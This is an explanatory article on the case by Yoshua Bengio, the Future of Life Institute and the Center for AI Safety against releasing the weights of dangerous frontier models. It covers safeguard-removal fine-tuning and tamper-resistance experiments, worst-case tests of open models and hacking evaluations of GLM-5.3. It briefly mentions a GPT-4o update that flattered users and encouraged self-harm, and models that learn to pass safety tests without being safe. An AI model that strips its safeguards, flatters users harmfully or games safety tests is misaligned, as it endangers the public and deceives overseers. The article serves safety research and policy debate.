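# Yoshua Bengio, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety on the dangers of open-weight frontier AI

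## What open weights are, and the argument against releasing some of them

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine what it does. A chatbot turns the user's text into numbers, then multiplies and adds these with its weights through many layers to predict the next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until these predictions are good. After that, anyone can use the model with just the weights and a fairly short program to run them. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which fit on a USB stick, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Producing the weights is the expensive part. The same report puts the computing cost of training Google's Gemini at $191 million.

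People can use a closed model only through its developer's website, app or programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The weights stay on computers that the developer controls. ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models, and most frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest general capability of their time, are closed. In October 2026 the top eight models on the leaderboard of the testing firm Artificial Analysis were all closed, though open models trailed by only a few months, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised reporting by MIT Technology Review. Open weights are common below the frontier. According to the OECD's *AI openness*, open-weight models made up more than half of the foundation models (general models on which others build products) offered commercially in 2025.

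The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) have argued that publishing weights becomes dangerous once models are capable enough. But much of the industry supports open-weight AI. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter backing it. Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, joined within days and that Anthropic did not.

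### Between closed and open

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven levels of access that developers can give outsiders, each adding something to the one before.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing: only the developer uses the model | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
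| API access | Build the model into their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Train the model further for their own needs, through the developer | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download the model and run it on their own computers | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions on use | Also study and rerun the training, under a licence that forbids some uses | BLOOM (BigScience) |
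| Fully open | Use, change and share everything | GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) |

Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative, in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), reserves the term for systems that come with the freedom to use, study, modify and share them. Meta's Llama models don't qualify, because their licence restricts use and Meta doesn't release the training code. The difference matters little for the dangers, because most of them arise from releasing the weights, whatever else the developer publishes, and criminals can ignore a licence that forbids harmful uses.

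A developer can also move through the levels in a staged release, giving access first to a few testers, then to larger groups, and publishing the weights last or never. In August 2026, for example, the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills, for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic permanently withhold the weights of their comparable models, and require organisations to register before using the versions most capable of finding and exploiting security holes.

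### What holding the weights allows

Every request to a closed model passes through machines that the developer controls. Anthropic, for example, automatically screens requests for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons, and it can shut down accounts. People who download a model can use it without the developer seeing what they do. They can run it offline, keep using a version that the developer has since replaced, examine its internal calculations, and combine it with other models. Most importantly, they can fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour, and then share the altered copy. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards, the measures that keep a model from helping people cause harm. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning, but they set the terms.

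Downloading a model is easier than running it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve or fine-tune. Smaller ones run on a single device.

Open weights give small firms a capable model that they could never have afforded to train. They can adapt it to legal drafting or medical notes, or to a language with too few speakers to interest a large company. A hospital can run the model on its own computers and keep patient records on site. The value of these benefits is hard to estimate. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* cites an estimate that €1 billion invested in open-source software in the EU in 2018 yielded €65–95 billion in economic impact, and suggests that open AI models might have a similar effect, but nobody has measured the equivalent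 for AI. The effect on competition is also unclear. Free weights help small companies that build applications, but a large developer whose model becomes the standard can add other people's improvements to its own products and hire the people who made them.

Researchers need a model's weights for some work, including much of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. With open weights, outside experts can check a developer's claims about its model, and security testers can attack it with the same tools a real attacker would have. Defenders can run the model on their own systems to look for weaknesses before someone else finds them. The weights alone do not let anyone repeat the original training, which also requires the data and the training code.

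Open models also have a political benefit. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change told MIT Technology Review that the clearest case for them is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, goes further, describing them as the only thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism.

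### The three parties and their links

Yoshua Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, a large academic institute for deep learning. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. After ChatGPT appeared, he turned to AI's risks, and he has since led the *International AI Safety Report*, which some 30 countries set up to review the science.

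The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. It lobbies governments, runs public campaigns and gives grants. The physicist Max Tegmark founded and chairs it, and Anthony Aguirre is its chief executive.

The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco nonprofit that does technical research and takes part in policy debates. The machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks co-founded and directs it. The center is best known for a one-sentence statement of May 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

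Bengio has ties to both organizations, so the three are not independent voices. He signed the CAIS statement two months after signing FLI's open letter, which called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He testified before a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, and in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) he thanks Hendrycks and Richard Mallah, among others, for their feedback. Mallah joined FLI in 2014, according to his profile at the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), and FLI's page on him lists him as Principal AI Safety Strategist. FLI was also among the early donors to LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI, and Fortune (2026) still listed FLI among the backers in January 2026.

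The agreement of the three should count for less than three separate judgments would, although these connections are not unusual in a small field and commenting on a draft is not the same as agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report* is a partial exception, since more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition and they differ on how severe the risks are. Some support also comes from people with an interest in openness. Z.ai publishes the weights of its own frontier models, and the framework by Tse and colleagues, which it produced with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, also treats release as irreversible.

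### The argument

Bengio, FLI and CAIS have made their case in different places and with different emphases, but their arguments share three premises and a conclusion.

1. Nobody can recall published weights, and the people who hold them can remove their safeguards.
2. Some models have, or will have, dangerous capabilities (abilities that could cause mass harm in the wrong hands, such as substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks), and openness puts these in more hands.
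3. The resulting harm falls on people who had no say in the release, so the developer alone should not decide on it.

*Conclusion:* developers should not openly release models above some level of danger without outside approval.

The argument needs all three premises. If a developer could take a model back, it could release first and correct its mistakes later, as companies do with closed models. If the model could do nothing dangerous, it would not matter that the release was permanent. Someone who accepted only the first two premises could conclude that developers should be very careful, but still leave the decision to them. The third premise is the reason to involve an outsider, though it does not settle whether that should be a regulator, a licensing body or an independent evaluator.

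The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that above the threshold, the expected harm is greater than the benefits of openness. Hendrycks comes close to defending it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They grant that open weights bring clear benefits and can even advance safety research. But they argue that a model with the skills of an expert virologist, for example, should stay closed because it could enable amateurs to engineer catastrophic biological weapons. They add that people often find ways to make a model more capable after its release, so tests before release may understate what it will be able to do. They therefore want thorough testing and independent evaluation before the release of any model suspected of such dangerous abilities, and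 they reject promises to publish weights whatever the risks.

The harm from a pandemic would far outweigh the money start-ups save by using open-weight models. Hacking is a closer call, because the people who defend computer systems use the same models as the people who attack them. So the assumption that the harms of release outweigh the benefits is safest for the most extreme capabilities, and anyone who applies the argument to less dangerous ones has more to prove.

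The argument applies only to models above some threshold of capability, although both supporters and opponents sometimes treat it as a case against open models in general. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Bengio (2025) said that open weights are "not a black and white thing" and placed them roughly in the middle of a range from sharing everything to sharing nothing. He said that open models spread power and speed up research, including research on safety, and that his own group was using the leading ones. But he worried that once open models gain dangerous capabilities, it will be impossible to keep bad actors from using them. His concern went beyond weapons, since a person who wanted humanity gone could simply instruct a very powerful model to pursue goals opposed to ours. He added that open models of that power had not yet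 been released. The limits on access that he had proposed to the Senate in 2023 likewise applied only past a critical level of competence.

So a person can accept the whole argument and still welcome every open model published so far. *Beyond the Binary* (2025), a survey of practice in the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. The question had become practical by late September 2026, when Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, published a report arguing that GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it.

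Critics dispute different parts of the argument. Some reject the first premise, that safeguards can always be removed, because a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns what safeguards would otherwise have to block. Others reject the second premise, denying that openness adds much danger to what closed models, earlier open models and other tools already make possible. Tse and colleagues find no substantial evidence that openness worsens the risk of losing control of AI. Critics of the third premise may agree that the public has a stake but deny that an outside gatekeeper would protect the public's interests, since the power to approve releases could end up with the same few governments and companies that open models are supposed to keep in check.

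## Why release cannot be undone: Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety

The premise that release is permanent combines three claims. Nobody can recall the copies of a published model. People who hold a copy can train its safeguards away. And a model can become more capable after release, as people find better ways to fine-tune it and connect it to new tools. It helps to separate these claims because permanent copies would matter much less if the safeguards held, since copies that reliably refused to help with a bioweapon would pose little threat.

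### Copies, safeguards and later capability

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published a few months later, which people downloaded more than 3 million times a month. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) use these two cases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* to explain why release is irreversible. A website can stop hosting a model, which makes it harder to find, but existing copies still work. Tse and colleagues point out that a corrected version of an open model helps only those who choose to install it.

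Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a person running the model at home can leave them out. Others, such as trained refusals, are part of the weights, and fine-tuning can remove them. Casper and colleagues estimate that even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning (each a small adjustment of the weights), an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The largest models need more expensive hardware, but only one group has to do the work, since it can publish the altered copy. Thousands of text models with disabled safeguards are already online.

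Llama 3.1 405B illustrates the claim about later capability. Meta published it in July 2024, when training models to reason at length before answering was not yet common. OpenAI released its first such model that September, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training them in January 2025. Anyone who had kept Llama's weights could then add reasoning training, as Nous Research did in 2025 to make Hermes 4. Meta could hardly have tested for this before the release. Nobody has shown that this training made Llama dangerous, and better open models were available by then, so the problem is most serious for the best open model of its time. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should judge an open model by what a well-resourced group could later get out of it, and therefore treat it as dangerous at a lower level of tested ability than a closed one.

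### What Hendrycks would keep closed

Dan Hendrycks argued early on that release is dangerous because it cannot be undone. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) imagine several research teams with a model that could speed up biology research but also help someone build a weapon. If most of the teams think publication is too risky but one disagrees, that team can publish anyway and decide for all of them. If it has misjudged the risk and someone develops a bioweapon, "it would be too late to reverse course".

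They wanted developers to show that a model posed minimal risk of catastrophic harm before open-sourcing it. Companies would offer the most dangerous abilities only through cloud services, after checking who the customer was, and would try to keep biological data out of the training of general-purpose systems. They did not want these limits to become an excuse for secrecy, so they said developers should still publish useful and harmless information, such as the facts about training data that outsiders need to study bias or copyright.

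*Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks's 2025 paper with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats advanced AI as a matter of national security. It proposes a strategy of deterrence, competitiveness and nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. It compares control over advanced AI chips to control over fissile material, and urges states to protect model weights from theft. This bears directly on open release because a terrorist who downloads published weights gets the same file as one who steals them. Guarding a model with an expert virologist's skills would achieve little if another company gave away an equivalent one. The paper's demand is narrower than that of the 2023 paper, which put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to open-source an AI system. The 2025 paper asks for independent evaluation where there is reason to suspect dangerous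 abilities.

Keeping models closed can also have irreversible effects. Hendrycks's 2023 paper warns that governments might respond to misuse by keeping AI in the hands of a trusted few, which could lead to a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove. A developer that withholds a model for a year can still publish it afterwards. The danger of concentrated power comes from a lasting policy of keeping the best models closed, though a series of individually sensible delays could add up to such a policy.

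### A worked illustration

The permanence of release is a reason to wait, but its strength depends on how likely a grave danger is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model will be useful for two periods. Open release yields benefits worth 10 a period and closed access yields 7. There is a probability *p* that someone discovers a grave danger in the first period. The resulting harm is 200 if copies are already in circulation, and 20 if the developer can still withdraw the model.

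- Opening at once is worth 20 − 200*p*.
- Keeping the model closed for one period, and opening it only if no danger appears, is worth 7 + 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, which comes to 17 − 30*p*.

Waiting is better only if *p* exceeds 3/170, or about 1.8%. At a probability of 1%, opening at once is worth 18 and waiting 16.7. At 5%, the values are 10 and 15.5. The threshold rises to 15% if the harm once copies are out is 50 instead of 200.

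The example assumes that one clean period proves the model safe, which may not hold because its capabilities could grow later. Suppose the danger still has a probability *q* of appearing in the second period after a clean first one. Opening the model is then worth 10 − 200*q* and keeping it closed is worth 7 − 20*q*, so the developer should open it only if *q* is below about 1.7%.

Because release cannot be undone, a fairly small chance of disaster can justify waiting. But deciding whether to release a model still requires estimating that chance and the damage, which both depend on how much danger openness adds.

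### An attempt to make safeguards last

CAIS has also tried to solve the problem technically. If fine-tuning could not remove a model's safeguards, developers could publish the weights with far less risk. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks co-wrote, presented a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR).

They began with a version of Llama 3 that has 8 billion weights, and trained it to lose its knowledge of a dangerous subject. Then they rehearsed attacks on it. In each round they fine-tuned the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and checked how well the result could predict dangerous text. They then adjusted the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would achieve less. They repeated this 750 times, while also training the model to keep its ordinary abilities. In symbols, they looked for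 weights *θ* that make this sum as small as possible:

*a* · E[*D*(attack(*θ*))] + *b* · *R*(*θ*)

Here E is the average over the simulated attacks. *D* is low when the attacked model's predictions on dangerous text are still very uncertain, and *R* is low when the model still handles harmless text as it did before. The constants *a* and *b* weight these two goals.

To test the result, they ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, each 500 steps long by default. They then gave the attacked models multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of expert knowledge that is close to what weapons work requires but is not itself hazardous. Random guessing scores 25%.

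| Subject | Dangerous knowledge: original model | With TAR, before attacks | With TAR, after attacks (average) | General knowledge: original model | General knowledge with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

Earlier methods did much worse. One of them, RMU, reduced the biosecurity score to 31.2%, but the attacks brought it back up to 64.9%. TAR lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 percentage points, averaged over the three subjects, which is a lot for a developer whose model has to compete. Averaging over attacks also understates the risk, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that some kinds of fine-tuning could still defeat TAR.

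Researchers at Princeton and Google soon retested TAR. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) note that its developers had claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps. They repeated three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random element in the training. The published scores fell within the range of results. But the best run of each attack scored more than 60% on the biosecurity questions, close to the original model's score, so an attacker could defeat the safeguard just by trying a few more times.

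The damage to ordinary abilities was also greater than the first tests had shown. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model's score fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" The current version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps and thanks several of the retesters for discussions.

The approach has done no better in later work. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used computers provided by CAIS to attack 21 open-weight models in nine ways. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test. Every model, including the five with special defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model that used it scored about 18% on the general test before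 any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended version. The benchmark measures whether models refuse harmful requests, where TAR's developers had reported only modest gains, so it does not directly test their main claim, which was about dangerous knowledge. Most of the models were small, but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion weights, were just as vulnerable.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

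A more promising defence is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology text that could help with weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remaining data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tasks, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on dangerous biology text, more than ten times as many as models protected by the best earlier methods.

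This is the best evidence against the claim that people can always remove safeguards easily. An attacker must find good material and train the model on it, which is harder than making it stop refusing. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding another safeguard helped with this, but none of their defences survived an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information. Their models were also far smaller than frontier ones, and Casper and colleagues note that one form of filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

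Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. A general-purpose model can do without most advanced virology, but attacking a computer system takes largely the same knowledge as defending it, and a model without that knowledge would be a worse programmer. So the objection from data filtering has some force for biological weapons but rather little, so far, for cyberattacks.

### Sixteen open problems

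Hendrycks and Bengio wrote *Open Technical Problems* with 20 others, and it appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026. It is the fullest account of what researchers would have to solve to make open frontier models safer, and it divides 16 problems into five groups.

| Group | Problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | How well filtering works for different kinds of harm; how to filter across languages, media and model sizes; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data |
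| Tamper-resistant training | How to remove knowledge durably; how to give a model false beliefs about hazardous procedures without side effects; how to stop it from using harmful information that it looks up |
| Tests under tampering | How to build rigorous benchmarks; which modifications a worst-case test should include; how to identify the attacks and defences that matter; how to test thousands of models |
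| Staged release | Whether outsiders can reconstruct the parts of a model that its developer holds back; how to make such divided models fast and cheap enough; whether tying models to particular hardware or encrypting them is practical |
| Tracing models | How to put lasting watermarks in weights; how to work out which models another model descends from; how to prove what training a model received |

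The last two groups would help developers notice problems before publishing the weights and help everyone else find out afterwards where a model had spread, but they would not make a published model harder to misuse.

Developers report doing little of this. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open language models of 2025, one from each organisation. Six mentioned filtering or selecting data for safety. Only OpenAI described testing its model, gpt-oss, under tampering, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Some developers may have taken precautions without writing about them, but then outsiders cannot check or learn from their work. Commercial incentives are also weak, since a company pays for better safeguards while others get most of the benefit.

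The paper therefore calls for openness about research, evaluations and methods of managing risk, as well as about weights. It also criticises developers whose licences or technical restrictions hinder good-faith safety testing. On these points, Hendrycks and Bengio ask for more openness than most publishers of open-weight models provide. They and their co-authors expect a good future to include both open and closed models, because some models might enable serious misuse if open and others might concentrate too much power if closed.

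### California's SB 1047

California's legislators faced the problem of irreversibility in 2024, when they considered SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to take precautions against disasters such as mass-casualty attacks if their models cost more than $100 million to train. CAIS's advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored the bill, and FLI supported it. Bengio supported it too, signing a letter with Geoffrey Hinton and two other professors that called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation.

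One clause required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which in the early text included all copies and derivatives. Critics replied that no developer could promise this for a model that strangers had downloaded, so the clause would in effect ban open weights above the threshold. In June Wiener amended the bill so that the duty covered only models under the developer's own control. This answered the objection, but it also meant that the clause no longer applied to copies already released. In August the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else might switch off.

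The ease of removing safeguards caused a further dispute. The final bill still required developers to take reasonable care that their models, including versions altered by others, would not cause such disasters. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model, and used enough computing power, would take over responsibility for the altered version. Removing safeguards costs a tiny fraction of that, so the original developer would have remained responsible for the copies most likely to do harm. Supporters saw this as a sensible incentive to test models before publishing them. Meta and other opponents said it would discourage open release, which was probably true for models whose safeguards anyone could remove.

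The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His veto message did not mention open weights. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require them to be able to shut down their models.

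## How much danger openness adds: the International AI Safety Report and later evidence

A permanent release matters only if it adds real danger. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 is the broadest review of the evidence on whether it does. Bengio chaired the project, which countries agreed to support at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The 96 contributing experts included a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the experts added a section on open-weight models for the full Report. Anthropic, Meta and Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai) were among the companies that reviewed it.

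The experts recommend no specific policies. A disclaimer states that the Report does not represent the views of its chair, Bengio, although he had ultimate responsibility for it. The Report is therefore evidence about whether openness adds danger, but not about who should decide on releases.

### Eight pages on open weights

The section on open weights takes up eight of the document's more than 200 pages. The experts use the same seven levels of access as the 2026 edition and treat each as a trade-off. They say open models are cheaper to access, easier to adapt and open to closer outside scrutiny.

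Their main worry is misuse by people who could not have trained such a model themselves. Open weights can also make closed models easier to attack, because flaws that attackers find in an open model sometimes exist in closed ones too.

Another worry is that flaws spread. If an open model is biased, or has learned to pass safety tests without being safe, every product built on it may have the same flaw, and old copies keep it even after the developer publishes a corrected version. But many more people can search an open model for flaws, which helps the developer improve the next release.

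The experts warn governments against rules that nobody could enforce. For example, a law could require developers to put a hidden mark in all AI-written text, but anyone running an open model could remove it. The experts also point out that closed weights can leak, as those of Llama 3.1 405B reportedly did shortly before Meta published them, so developers of closed models need safeguards that don't depend on controlling access.

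Much of the evidence on both danger and competition was missing. Most research did not measure how much risk openness itself added. The experts expect governments with different priorities to reach different conclusions, and write that "there is no single correct answer".

Bengio sounds more worried when he speaks for himself than he does in the Report. In a talk for FAR.AI, he raised the fear that someone could turn a powerful open model against humanity, whereas the Report's section on open weights mentions loss of control only in passing, as one of the flaws that copies might share. After OpenAI published early test results for its model o3, he added a note to the Report as chair, writing that the trend could have "profound implications for AI risks", though he admitted that no information yet confirmed or ruled out major new dangers. He and the Report rely on much the same facts, but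 he gives more weight to what future models might do.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that an open release adds beyond what closed models and other existing technology already make possible. A chatbot that recites facts about a virus adds little danger if the same facts are in any university library. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made the idea central to the debate with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They proposed six steps for anyone assessing a danger from open models:

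1. Describe the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked earlier studies of cyberattacks, bioweapons, disinformation and other dangers against these steps and concluded that the research was not good enough to show how much risk open models added.

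The idea soon influenced American policy. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had asked the Commerce Department for advice on open weights, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) responded in July 2024. It compared open models with closed ones and with other existing technology, and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for now, monitor the risks, and prepare to act if the evidence changed.

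The NTIA's advice depended on who bore the burden of proof. When evidence is scarce, comparing marginal risks favours release if critics must show danger, and caution if developers must show safety. Hendrycks and his co-authors had argued in 2023 that the burden should fall on developers.

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 described a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by its marginal risk, though Kapoor and Bommasani were both in the writing group. The evidence it cites is mixed. In early studies of chatbots from 2023, people with AI and the internet found information related to bioweapons about as often as people with only the internet. But several studies found that the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion had significantly increased the creation of child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual sexual images. This is the clearest case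 of harm from openness, and it involved models far less capable than today's frontier ones.

### Ten small steps

Small marginal risks can add up to a large total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 0.1%, and that each of ten successive open releases adds another 0.1 percentage points. A regulator compares each model with what was available just before it and accepts any increase of up to 0.2 points. All ten models pass, and the yearly chance rises to 1.1%, eleven times the original. If the regulator had instead measured every release against the original 0.1% and allowed a total increase of 0.5 points, it would have stopped the sixth.

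The Report calls this problem a "boiling frog" scenario. It proposes deciding how much total risk is tolerable before comparing individual releases. It adds that better defences could keep the total down even as models improve, so the increases need not add up as they do in the example.

It is still sensible for a single company to compare its model with the last one, because holding back achieves little if a rival has already published something equally dangerous. But each of the ten developers could make the same argument, and a government's rule would apply to all of them. Marginal risk is therefore more useful for judging what one release changes than for deciding what the rules should be.

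### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an expert attacker could make it. Eric Wallace and colleagues describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on difficult problems and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on practice hacking contests in a programming environment.

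The altered model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open models, but it did not substantially advance what open models could do. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

This was a harder test than most developers attempt, since few attackers could match OpenAI's skill at training its own model. But OpenAI kept control of o3 and would not control an altered gpt-oss, so the comparison between them is only partly reassuring. A model outside its developer's control can be more dangerous than a more capable one that the developer controls. The objection about small steps also applies to the comparison with earlier open models, and the experiment could not cover training methods invented later.

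### How far behind are open models?

The gap between open and closed models matters because closed models give early warning. If a closed model develops a dangerous ability, the gap is roughly the time defenders have before an open model can do the same.

In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* put the gap at less than a year and said it was shrinking. The update also said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added protections to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. These protections included real-time monitoring, which a developer cannot impose on downloaded weights. The 2026 edition, published in February 2026, said that open models have benefits, especially for people with few resources, but warned that misuse of these models is harder to prevent and trace.

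Later measurements are more exact. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that its hacking tests in July 2026 placed leading open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In the same month, its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. It judged the model's general abilities similar to those of a closed model from December 2025, and its hacking abilities similar to those of one from February 2026.

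The latest figures are from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

| Source | Date | Ability | Open models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, second update | November 2025 | General | Leading open models | Less than a year |
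| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Leading open models | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

It is less clear that the gap is still shrinking. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on its release in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. The gap then grew to 93 days because a month passed without a better open model. These figures leave out the models that companies keep to themselves, so open models may be further behind than the figures suggest.

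The danger can grow even if the gap stays constant, because an open model three months behind the frontier in 2026 can do far more than one three months behind in 2024. The best open model now matches a closed one from September 2026. That closed model was released more than a year after closed developers first added protections against biological misuse. Open models may still be less capable in biology, since developers can filter their training data, and AISI cautions against generalizing from its hacking tests to other fields.

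Measuring the gap in months can also understate the difference on the hardest tasks. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation, tested models on a simulated company network, where the full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and GLM-5.2 completed 11, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In another test, with 41 software flaws, the best closed models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Still, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real companies should be harder to break into.

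### GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has become the main test case for open models and hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published a month after the weights came out, compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and made it available only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

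GLM-5.3 could also build complete, working attacks without human help. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's tests, but did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased the hacking ability available to criminals, though they acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it stands to gain if customers and governments come to distrust open ones. Its comparison of safeguards also matters less than it seems, because people with the weights can train away even strong refusals. Its finding about the model's capability is more important, and others broadly agree with it. CAISI had already judged the model the most capable open one at hacking. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 complex simulated attacks at least once, the best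 result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It still trailed the leading models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it six to seven months behind closed models on hacking, and warned that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

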